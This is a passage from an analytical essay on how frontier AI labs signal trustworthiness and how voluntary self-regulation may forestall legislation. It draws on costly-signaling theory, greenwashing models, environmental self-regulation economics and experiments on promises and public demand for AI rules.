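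Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more types by separating when a cost falls due from whether later conduct affects it. Applied to labs, the four look like this:

| | Same cost whatever the lab does later | Cost depends on what the lab does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: building a testing facility | Reducible cost: a deposit that the lab gets back if it keeps its word |
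| Paid later | Installment cost: staffing that facility for years | Tied hands: a fine for breaking a pledge |

Quek tested how convincing people find each type. He asked 1,707 American adults how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war over disputed territory after it had sent a signal with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 out of 10. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, only a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0. Reducible costs made it more credible at both 2 and 10. The participants were judging threats between imaginary countries, so this is indirect evidence about promises between companies, but it counts against the hope that small gestures gradually build trust.

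Sunk costs have a deeper weakness, which Patell and Guest (2026) identify in *Demonstrating Restraint*. The paper examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that spending money up front does little, because an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from being trusted, and so would pay at least as much. The lab example has the same problem if a reputation for sincerity is worth 10 to a sincere lab but 20 to an opportunist. The opportunist then pays 15 for access and is still 5 better off.

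Patell and Guest raise two further problems that also apply to companies. Intentions can change, since new leaders may not share the aims of those who sent the signal. Power can also change, so a lab that keeps its promises while its rivals can retaliate may stop once it has a commanding lead, when a damaged reputation may do it little harm. They consider reducible costs, such as assets held in escrow and forfeited if the promise is broken, among the more promising signals. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gain from breaking the promise, and they doubt this is achievable for a state seeking dominance. It is easier to imagine between two companies of similar size.

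### Telling only the good news

A lab can also mislead without lying, by publishing good results and withholding bad ones. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) presents an economic model of this practice in environmental reporting. In one of its examples, a cruise line promoted its advanced wastewater systems, which it had installed on 3 of its 26 ships. In another, US electric utilities in a voluntary federal program reported lower greenhouse gas emissions for 1995 to 2003 while their actual emissions rose. The program's rules let them report only their successful projects.

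In a simplified version of the model, a firm has two projects, and each succeeds with probability r. A success adds 1 to the firm's value and a failure adds nothing. The manager learns each result early with probability θ, and can publish it or withhold it but cannot falsify it. Investors know r and θ and value the firm accordingly. If the manager publishes one success and nothing else, an activist may investigate, and punishes the firm if it was hiding a failure.

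The manager faces a real choice only after learning of one success and one failure. If there is no penalty, the manager always publishes only the success. Investors allow for the possibility that the manager is hiding a failure, but they cannot be sure that the manager knew the other result, so they still value the firm more highly than if the manager had disclosed the failure.

Now let the expected penalty, meaning the size of the penalty times the chance of incurring it, be at least 1. Hiding only the failure no longer pays. The manager publishes both results if

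r < 1/(2 − θ)

and otherwise publishes neither. If the manager has a 50 percent chance of learning each result, the cutoff is about 0.67. A firm whose projects succeed 40 percent of the time becomes fully open, while one whose projects succeed 80 percent of the time goes silent. Investors already expect the better firm to do well, so it gains little by announcing a success and loses a lot by admitting a failure. They value it at about 1.27 if it says nothing and at 1 if it publishes both results. The penalty has stopped greenwashing by both firms, but the public now learns less from the better one.

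The effect depends on how much the firm knows about its own results. If the manager has a 90 percent chance of learning each result, the cutoff rises to about 0.91 and the better firm also publishes both, because investors now take silence as a sign of bad news. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for policies that push firms to measure their environmental impact, even if measuring it does not directly help the environment.

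AI developers have the same reason to report selectively. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges this about model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits. By Lyon and Maxwell's reasoning, if critics attack a lab for a one-sided safety report, a well-regarded lab may publish less. This risk is smaller if outsiders know that the lab tests its models thoroughly, so requiring labs to test would make silence harder to explain even if they weren't required to publish. Lyon and Maxwell's model doesn't show whether penalties make anything safer, because the firm in it cannot choose how likely its projects are to succeed.

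Mutual testing is only a partial remedy, because the labs still choose which models to offer. Each lab also has some reason to be lenient, since its rival is about to publish a report on that lab's models.

### One act, several audiences

Rivals, employees, customers, investors and legislators look for different things in the same joint test. Customers want to know whether a product will misbehave, which a test of released models partly answers. Rivals care more about unreleased models and how fast they are being developed, and such a test reveals little about either. Employees are harder to mislead because they can compare the published account with what they see at work. Investors may conclude that the lab is among the leaders or that strict regulation has become less likely, and either belief could lead them to fund faster development. Legislators may conclude that the industry has the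 danger under control.

Bayes' rule can show how large the error is. A rival and a legislator both start out 50 percent sure that the lab is not an opportunist. The rival knows that 80 percent of opportunists would pass the test, so it is 54 percent sure after the lab passes. The legislator assumes that only 20 percent would pass and ends up 83 percent sure. The legislator's reasoning is sound, but the assumption about the test is wrong. The difference of about 28 points is undeserved credit, or reputational cover.

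The incentive to fake also varies with the audience. In the two-lab game at d = 0.4, having a careful rival raises a careful lab's payoff by 0.46 (from 0.24 to 0.70), but a fast lab's by only 0.18 (from 0.42 to 0.60). The careful lab therefore has more reason to spend money on reassuring its rival, so even a sunk cost could be informative between labs. With legislators, the incentives are probably reversed. A law that requires care changes little for a lab that is already careful and may restrain its competitors, whereas a lab that intends to race would spend a lot to avoid the law. Legislators could therefore have much less reason than a rival lab to trust the same expensive gesture.

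Even people in the same audience can disagree about what a signal means. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's signals affected their judgment of a country's resolve. But legislators with different general outlooks on foreign policy varied considerably in how credible they found the signals.

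In *Brownwashing*, a University of Michigan News account of later research on environmental reporting, Lyon says that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely". The research found more greenwashing among growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects. Frontier labs are growing quickly and care what regulators think, so they resemble the companies most tempted to greenwash.

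*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four types of costly signal to AI. It classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, spending on test facilities as a sunk cost, sustained verification as an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. One case study covered the release of language models. Specialists received OpenAI's long account of GPT-4's risks well, but CSET judged that it did less to persuade a wider audience of the company's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. CSET was more favorable to Anthropic, which had held back its model Claude until another company released something comparable. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

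Such a delay is a good signal only to someone who knows the product was ready. A lab with an unfinished model could describe its lateness as restraint, and a customer could not tell the difference.

A more recent case gives outsiders more to examine. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release publicly because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic gave selected partners access so they could strengthen their defenses first. A legislator could reasonably see this as restraint, since Anthropic was giving up sales. A rival could see it as proof that Anthropic had pulled ahead and a reason to hurry, and an investor could see it as an advertisement.

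### How hard each kind of cooperation is to fake

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests judging a signal by how hard it would be to send without doing what it stands for. By that test, the five kinds of cooperation rank as follows, hardest to fake first.

| Kind of cooperation | What an opportunist would have to do |
|---|---|
| Limits on pace, with outside verification | Hide a major research program from people who have access to the company |
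| Common standards with independent audits | Meet the written standard and cut corners where it is silent |
| Mutual testing | Offer only models that it expects to do well |
| Information sharing | Share harmless findings and withhold the rest |
| Joint statements | Sign |

This order also roughly matches how much a lab gives up for each kind, but a limit on pace keeps its rank only if outsiders can check it. Without verification, a sincere lab slows down while an opportunist signs and carries on as before. The sincere lab then gives up more to send the signal than the opportunist does, which is the reverse of what Spence's model requires, so an unverified limit is no better evidence than a joint statement.

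Audits can also reveal little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that verifying a company's claims has limited value if the claims are trivial, such as having thought about safety before a release. It recommends that auditors assess companies against outside standards, including informal best practice. An auditor who checks only what a lab has chosen to promise may learn less than a competitor looking for faults.

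Information sharing is occasionally a stronger signal than its position suggests, because a lab that reports a serious incident nobody else knew about has disclosed something an opportunist would prefer to keep secret. But a few candid reports cannot show that the lab has nothing else to report.

Observers should be careful about treating refusal as proof of bad intentions. In the worked example, only an opportunist turns the evaluators away, because access costs a sincere lab just 4. If trade secrets or legal risk raised that cost to 12, sincere labs would refuse too, and observers could not tell from a refusal which kind of lab had made it.

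## Models of self-regulation that forestalls law

Legislators who overrate a safety test may decide not to regulate the labs, but an industry can also forestall a law without misleading anyone. It can give the public enough of what the law would provide that nobody finds it worthwhile to campaign for the law. Economists have modeled this kind of self-regulation since the 1990s, mostly for pollution, and their models help show when it leaves the public worse off.

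### An offer that stops a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) describes a game with three moves. An industry first decides how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organize, which takes money and effort, for example to learn about the problem and run a campaign. Finally, a law can pass, but only if citizens have organized. The industry keeps citizens out of politics by making them better off, whereas a company usually keeps a competitor out of its market by threatening the competitor's profits.

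Suppose a law would be worth 10 to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them 4, leaving them with 6. If firms voluntarily provide benefits worth 6, a law would add only 4, which is no more than the campaign would cost. The citizens therefore don't campaign, and they end up with the same 6 they would have had after campaigning. If each unit of benefit costs the firms 1, they pay 6 instead of 10, and the 4 they save equals what the citizens would have spent on the campaign.

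Forestalling the law is therefore not harmful in itself. If the firms offered 7, both sides would be better off than with the law. But the example assumes that citizens can tell what the offer is worth and that the firms do not affect the cost of organizing.

If the offer appears to be worth 6 but delivers only 2, citizens still don't organize, and they lose 4. Reputational cover can cause this loss. The loss may be temporary, because citizens who discover the truth can still organize. A law would then add 8 at a cost of 4, bringing them back to 6.

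Now suppose the offer is honest but cooperation raises the cost of organizing from 4 to 8. For example, legislators might come to rely on the labs' joint body for advice, so that a campaign needs more experts and money to get a hearing. A campaign would now leave citizens with only 2, so an offer of 2 is enough to stop it. Citizens again lose 4, but an auditor who checked only whether the labs had kept their promises would find nothing wrong.

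Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this theory on releases of toxic chemicals across US states. They used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, since citizens who already belong to one are easier to organize. Toxic releases fell more in states with higher membership. This supports the link between threat and voluntary action, although members may also put pressure on firms as customers or neighbors. It doesn't show that the cuts prevented any laws. More direct evidence comes from the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, where modest voluntary programs reduced demand for strict rules among voters, activists and officials.

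### When a law might not pass

A campaign may fail, which makes a smaller offer sufficient. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, show that if a law is worth M, organizing costs k and the law passes with probability π once citizens organize, the offer needed is

V = M − k/π.

With M = 10 and k = 4, the firms must offer 5 if the law has an 80 percent chance of passing, 2 if it has a 50 percent chance, and nothing if it has a 40 percent chance or less. The offer still doesn't leave citizens worse off. Without it, a campaign with a 50 percent chance of success would have been worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 to them, which is less than the 2 they get. A small voluntary step may therefore reflect how weak the public's position already was.

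Lyon and Maxwell found that firms do not always do more as a law becomes more likely. Suppose organizing costs only 1 and benefits worth z cost the firms z²/20, so each extra benefit costs more to provide than the last. The full law would then cost them 5.

| Chance that the law passes | Offer needed | Cost of the offer to firms | Expected cost of risking the law | Firms' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
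| 15% | 3.3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | Make the offer |
| 50% | 8.0 | 3.20 | 2.50 | Risk the law |
| 90% | 8.9 | 3.95 | 4.50 | Make the offer |

When a law is unlikely, firms can prevent it with a cheap voluntary commitment. When it is nearly certain, they will have to pay to comply anyway and can save a little by acting first. At intermediate odds, preventing the law would require commitments almost as strict as the law itself, so firms make none and risk its passing. Labs that cooperate voluntarily while Congress shows little interest in legislating could therefore still be trying to forestall a law.

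Firms may also be unsure how easily their opponents can organize. Suppose that, in the original example, organizing costs 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability and any campaign would succeed. With the costs in the table, the firms do best to offer 7, which is enough to satisfy even a group that can organize for 3. If they knew the cost was 4, they would offer only 6. But greater uncertainty can also reduce the offer, because satisfying the most easily organized group may become too expensive.

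### Bargaining under threat

In these games, firms make their offer without negotiating. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, instead study a regulator who bargains with a polluter and can turn to legislation if the talks fail. They find that a regulator and a single firm can always reach an agreement that benefits both, and that the agreement generally reduces pollution more when legislation is more likely.

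Assume the same costs as before. If a law worth 10 to the public has a 50 percent chance of passing, the firm expects it to cost 2.5, so it will accept an agreement worth up to about 7.1 to the public. A regulator who cares only about the public's benefit will accept anything above 5. The possible agreements lie between 8 and 8.9 if the chance is 80 percent, and between 2 and 4.5 if it is 20 percent. A skilled negotiator at 20 percent therefore gets less than a poor one would at 80 percent.

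The main argument for keeping a credible threat of law while companies regulate themselves is that the threat may make self-regulation more effective. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that several scholars think voluntary schemes are most likely to work when a strong threat accompanies them. A research brief, *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, reports that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, but the threat of regulation reduced them significantly.

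Companies can weaken the threat of a law before bargaining begins. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a firm that first acts alone, then negotiates, and faces a law only if the talks fail. The regulator can make a law more likely by working harder for it. Suppose that a probability of p costs the regulator 10p². If the firm has done nothing, the regulator works hard enough to give a law a 50 percent chance. If the firm has already provided benefits worth 3, a law would add less, so the regulator works only for a 35 percent chance. The most the firm will concede then falls from about 7.1 to 6.4, and the firm gets a weaker agreement by having volunteered 3.

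Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that self-regulation reduces social welfare if a negotiated agreement follows but raises it if the regulator can only legislate. But if the regulator's effort makes the law stricter rather than more likely to pass, self-regulation has no effect on welfare. For AI, this suggests that a lab's unilateral safety policy could do some harm if the government later prefers a negotiated agreement to legislation.

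When an industry has several firms, they also have to decide who pays. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, point out that a firm can free-ride when the threatened law would apply to everyone. In the first example, suppose that three labs share the offer of 6 equally and pay 2 each. If one drops out, the other two would pay 3 each to replace its share, which is still less than the 3.3 that each would pay under the law. The third lab then avoids the law without paying anything. Segerson and Miceli warn that free-riding can also prevent any agreement.

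A voluntary program can also result from the failure to pass a law. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine *Regulation*, Lyon describes how the Clinton administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993, abandoned them by June amid strong opposition, and then adopted subsidies and voluntary programs. The programs came after the taxes had failed, so they didn't cause the defeat. But Lyon adds that an industry has more reason to fight a bill if it expects a friendly voluntary program to replace the bill once it is defeated.

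### Inviting a law that burdens rivals

A firm that can comply more cheaply than its competitors may want a law. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) considers two firms and a well-meaning government that doesn't know how much a cleaner technology costs. The government would require the technology if it were cheap, but at first thinks it is probably too expensive. The more efficient firm can't change the government's mind by announcing that the technology is cheap, because the firm would gain from the law even if the technology were expensive. It may persuade the government by adopting the technology voluntarily.

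In one of Denicolò's examples, each firm ordinarily earns a profit of 100. If the technology is cheap, the efficient firm loses nothing by adopting it early. The government infers from the early adoption that the technology is cheap and requires it, which raises that firm's profit to 156 and cuts its rival's to 25. If the technology is expensive, adopting it early reduces the efficient firm's profit to 56, and the law would later raise it only to 127. The firm would lose 44 now to gain 27 later, so it waits unless the period under the law counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the period before. Above that threshold, even a firm with an expensive technology sometimes adopts it early, and the government may then impose a law that does more harm than good.

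Denicolò cites the oil company Arco, which developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and then supported the strict fuel standards that California adopted in 1992, which the industry association opposed. Similarly, according to Lyon, DuPont volunteered in 1988 to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while it held a large lead in developing substitutes. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out, and DuPont gained more than anyone else. Lyon judges that the environmental benefits probably outweighed the loss of competition, so a law that benefits the company that invited it can also benefit the public.

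Lyon therefore distinguishes coordinated action by an industry, which usually aims to avoid a law, from action by a single firm, which may aim to get one passed. Denicolò adds another clue to a company's motive. A company trying to forestall a law would prefer no law at all, whereas one trying to burden its rivals may lobby for it.

AI may offer examples of both. A standards body that all the leading labs join looks more like an attempt to forestall law, while one lab's stricter safety policy could invite regulation of the others. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, it reported that it had introduced safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at reasonable cost. A government could use that information to require the same safeguards of every company. Smaller companies might find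 compliance harder, which gives some support to Cohere's complaint about rules written by the dominant labs.

### How well the models fit AI

Lyon's optimism about industry-wide self-regulation depends on citizens being able to return to politics if voluntary action disappoints them. This is less reassuring if AI causes irreversible harm in the meantime. Suppose again that an offer that looks worth 6 to citizens turns out to be worth 2. Citizens who find out can organize and recover their 6. But if the delay brings a 5 percent chance of a loss of 100 from a disaster the law would have prevented, they lose 5 on average and are left with 1. A serious accident might make organizing much easier, but only after the damage had occurred.

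Regulators also know much less than the labs, so the assumption that the public can value an offer is doubtful. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined voluntary commitments by frontier labs, including those made at the White House in 2023, and found that they relied on self-reporting without external verification. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI models in use, rates self-regulation the weakest. Three of the measures it considers need a trusted outside verifier, which pure self-regulation lacks. Independent auditors could fill only part of this gap, because the labs themselves are unsure what some safeguards are worth. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that its tests often cannot settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

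The simple example also assumes a good law, but regulators who know little may write a bad one. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses a model of an AI race to show that punishing all risk-taking can make society worse off. Voluntary agreements did better in that model, but they were binding, and other developers or an institution punished anyone who broke them. The result is a reason to prefer enforceable promises to a crude law, but it offers little support for promises without penalties.

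Foreign competitors can make a law easier or harder to forestall, depending on whether it covers them. If they cause 3 of the 10 units of harm and no domestic law can reach them, the law is worth only 7. A campaign would then leave citizens with a net gain of 3, so the domestic labs can stop it by offering 3. But a domestic law can cover foreign companies that sell in the country, whereas a voluntary scheme binds only its members. If outsiders caused 5 of the 10 units and the law covered them too, the members could honestly offer at most 5, which is less than the 6 needed to stop a campaign. An industry whose outsiders cause that much harm could forestall the law only by exaggerating its offer or making it harder for citizens to organize.

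### When a voluntary standard becomes the law

Supporters of voluntary standards reply that legislators can copy them. Holden Karnofsky, who led development of the third version of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he hoped company policies would become a "floor" for regulation if political will was strong, and that they might be the best available if it was weak. The 2023 White House commitments, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, were also meant to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

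There is good evidence that some laws have copied from the labs' voluntary policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies and finds that these informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the policies as a foundation for those laws. The labs' voluntary work therefore did not prevent all legislation.

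The labs' own standard could still have weakened the law. Denicolò notes that defenders of the forestalling theory can always argue that a law would have been stricter if firms had not acted first. Whether citizens gain from a copied standard depends on the law they would otherwise have had. Suppose a law written from scratch is worth 10 to citizens, has a 50 percent chance of passing and costs 4 to campaign for. Their average net gain is 1. If a law based on the labs' standard is worth only 7, but the existing text raises its chance to 80 percent and cuts the cost of campaigning to 2, their average net gain is 3.6. If the stronger law had instead had a 90 percent chance, their average net gain from it would have been 5, and the labs' standard would have left them worse off.

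A standard can also weaken before legislators copy it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. One reason it gave was an "anti-regulatory political climate", which fits Segerson and Miceli's prediction that companies promise less when a law is less likely. It also cited ambiguous test results and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A company cannot withdraw from a law in this way, so legislators who intend to copy a voluntary standard have reason to do so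 while it is still strong.

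## Experiments on promises between rivals and on public demand for law

A promise between labs slows the race only if rivals act on it, and it prevents a law only if citizens or officials respond by asking for less regulation. Researchers have tested both responses on volunteers, mostly with games played for small sums and surveys about environmental rules. Experimenters can give one group a promise and withhold it from another, which nobody can do with real AI companies, but the volunteers had far less at stake than a lab does.

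### Talking before a prisoner's dilemma

A purely selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma should ignore promises. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tested whether people do. Pairs of participants at the University of Amsterdam chose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each earned 8 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned nothing and the defector earned 12, so defecting always earned 4 more than cooperating. The pairs differed in how much contact they had before choosing.

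| Contact before the choice | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | Slightly more than 21% |
| Two minutes of talk, with promises forbidden | 43% |
| Two minutes of unrestricted talk | 77% |

When promises were allowed, most participants made one, and most people kept their word. He and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the total increase to people working out whether their partner was the cooperative type, and the rest to promises binding the people who made them. Participants who had scored as selfish on a separate test cooperated much less than the others when there was no contact, but that gap shrank or disappeared in the other conditions.

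David Sally's 1995 review of 35 years of experiments found that communication was the strongest and most reliable predictor of cooperation. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84 percent of those who could not. Balliet and colleagues put the average gain in cooperation across this literature at 40 percentage points.

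Balliet found a much larger effect for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46), and the public pledges that labs sign are written messages. The effect was also stronger in larger groups, which is encouraging because each extra rival makes care harder to sustain in the two-lab game.

The Amsterdam participants went home with an average of €14.60. Someone who dislikes lying may give up €4 to keep a promise, but a lab that keeps one may give up billions. The participants also made their choice minutes after speaking, whereas many people must carry out a lab's promise over several years, and some of them may never have agreed with it. But the heads of rival labs can meet repeatedly, and they probably know more about each other than two strangers learn in two minutes. The experiments are good evidence that a promise can change behavior without a penalty, but weak evidence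 that it would do so when the stakes are as high as a lab's.

A joint safety test could make labs more cooperative even if it revealed nothing about their intentions. He and colleagues note that in several earlier studies, conversation about irrelevant topics had little effect on cooperation. *Encouraging cooperation* found that discussion did help when it was part of an unrelated coordination task with real consequences. Its explanation is that such tasks bring cooperative norms to mind. Labs that test each other's models are doing something closer to a shared task than to small talk. But the researchers who run the test are not usually the executives who decide when to release a model, and a norm that forms among the researchers may not reach those executives.

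### Stag hunts and penalties

A promise should be easier to keep in a stag hunt, because a player who expects the other to cooperate gains nothing by cheating. Deciding whether to believe the promise is harder. Even a lab that plans to race does better against a careful rival, so it has a reason to promise to be careful even if it doesn't intend to be.

If a rival's confidence matched the cooperation rates in Amsterdam, it would be 43 percent after friendly talk without promises and 77 percent after explicit promises. Only the second figure is above the 64 percent threshold in the two-lab game at d = 0.4. The participants were playing a different game for small sums, so these percentages are only illustrative. They do suggest that labs miss much of the benefit of talking if they meet and exchange research but never say what they will refrain from doing.

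Punishments and rewards also increase cooperation in laboratory experiments. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 estimates, found an average effect of 0.70 standard deviations for punishments and 0.51 for rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both worked better when they cost something to administer than when they were free. Punishments were also more effective when people interacted repeatedly, as AI labs do.

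Centralizing the incentives made no detectable difference, so a standards body that fined its members might do as well as rivals who retaliated directly. The result for rewards somewhat supports Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which recruits favor the more responsible company. In typical experiments of this kind, however, players can see who failed to contribute, while a lab that was secretly breaking a limit would be harder to catch.

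### AI races with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is closer to the subject. Pairs of participants played a race much like Domingos and Han's, in which an unsafe step is faster but riskier than a safe one. Falling behind drove participants to choose unsafe development, and their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices.

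In the more hopeful model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that learns it is far behind stops taking risks, but the volunteers' behavior suggests that some people take more risks when they learn they are behind. If labs respond the same way, a joint exercise that ranks their models could push the labs with weaker models to hurry. The experiment cannot establish whether companies would react this way, because its participants were individuals and it focused on the size of the risk rather than on promises or rankings.

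War games lack this kind of control but let players bargain, lie and sign treaties. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, openly or in secret, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves at once.

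When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often gave it low priority in their own research. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and they often broke those agreements. No team delayed deploying such a system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

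The players were not unusually indifferent to safety. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and four were played by groups from AI companies. Several things weaken the result, however. The three facilitators had helped design the game, were reporting their own impressions, and had written records for only 17 sessions. In games with a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it wanted to comply or defect, which may have suggested defecting to them. Players could also defect on the last turn without facing retaliation.

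Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the best chance of a good outcome came from building trust over years and then signing agreements with rigorous verification. The games are poor evidence that verification helps, because the rules made defection harder for teams that had agreed on stronger checks. They are better evidence of how people who sincerely worry about AI can behave once they have a rival to beat. However, the players lost nothing real when a session ended in catastrophe, so a chief executive might be more careful.

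### Voluntary programs and support for law

The experiments on public opinion are closer to the real situation, because reading about a company's pledge in a survey is much like reading about it in the news. The central study is *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, which Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz published in 2018. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental regulation. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists.

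*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a 2019 article, describes a study of support for regulation on six environmental issues. Participants considered voluntary programs in which firms restrain their own behavior. Relatively modest programs made all three groups of participants less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

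The results for activists and officials matter most for the forestalling model, in which a law can pass only after somebody organizes a campaign. Voters may tell a pollster that they want a law without acting on it. If activists and officials lose interest, they may never start the campaign or draft the bill. The experiments show that voluntary programs can weaken demand for a law, but not how often companies adopt the programs for that reason or whether any bill failed as a result.

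Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, surveyed 1,564 people in connection with a Swiss national referendum on the conduct of the country's companies abroad. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Self-regulation by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. Because the law in question was real, these answers probably reflect more thought than answers about an imaginary bill.

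Survey respondents can judge only whether a pledge looks credible, so a pledge that earns a lab undeserved credit could presumably reduce support for a law as much as one that deserves the credit.

Exposing a weak voluntary scheme may not fully reverse the effect. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) reports another survey experiment, with 2,112 people, on how the public responds to accusations that companies exaggerate their environmental record. The accusations changed people's attitudes but only modestly changed the policies they wanted, and Kolcava doubts that short-run shifts in public opinion can keep companies in check. This weakens the argument that citizens who discover a scheme is weak will go back to demanding regulation.

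The closest experiment on AI itself concerns its environmental effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about those effects. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled technology. So favorable information can weaken demand for AI rules, at least on this subject. But the messages were not company pledges, and people may be less likely to believe good news about safety when it comes from the company selling the product.

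### Public opinion in 2026

American support for AI rules was high in 2026, despite three years of voluntary commitments. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies and preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. Majorities in both parties favored mandatory standards over deregulation, and 86 percent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier that year also found that majorities across the political spectrum said government had done too little about AI.

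Many Americans are also suspicious of the labs' motives. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults in June about regulations that AI companies had proposed. Forty-three percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent to protect the public, and 15 percent to do both equally. The remaining third were unsure. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, respondents trusted the government twice as much as they trusted Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe.

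These figures make it unlikely that cooperation has persuaded most Americans that a law is unnecessary. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how high support would have been without the pledges. High support also doesn't guarantee a law, because a pledge might satisfy the few officials who decide whether a bill moves forward.

Distrust of technology companies may do less to sustain public support for regulation than it seems to. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, but people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that the link between trust in industry and policy preferences depended on whether the analysis accounted for perceived risk. Both findings are correlations,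 but they are consistent with the idea that a pledge could weaken demand for law by making AI seem less dangerous, even among people who still distrust the companies.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that people who trust government are more supportive of both soft and strict AI rules, whereas *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no such relationship. The disagreement matters in the United States, where Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). If confidence affects support for government rules, some Democrats might come to prefer an industry body.

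*Governing Artificial Intelligence* also examined who people want to govern AI. It used a conjoint experiment, which presents policies with randomly varied features to find out which ones people care about. On average, respondents preferred government authority to private authority, whether the AI was for the workplace, policing or warfare. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Labs might therefore find it easier to forestall laws in some countries than in others.

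### When rivals and voters hear the same promise

The two groups of experiments don't contradict each other, because they measure different people's reactions, and one promise can reassure both rivals and voters. The features that make a promise useful to rivals also seem to reassure the public. Full membership matters to a lab because a capable outsider can make the lab's restraint pointless, and Malhotra and colleagues found that full membership had the greatest effect on demand for law. Rivals also need a promise to be credible, and Kolcava and colleagues found that credibility matters to voters too. Making a pledge stronger therefore doesn't keep it from forestalling legislation, although a strong pledge may leave the public with less need for a law. The public loses most from a promise that voters find credible but rivals know to be weak, because it reduces the demand for law without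 slowing any lab down.

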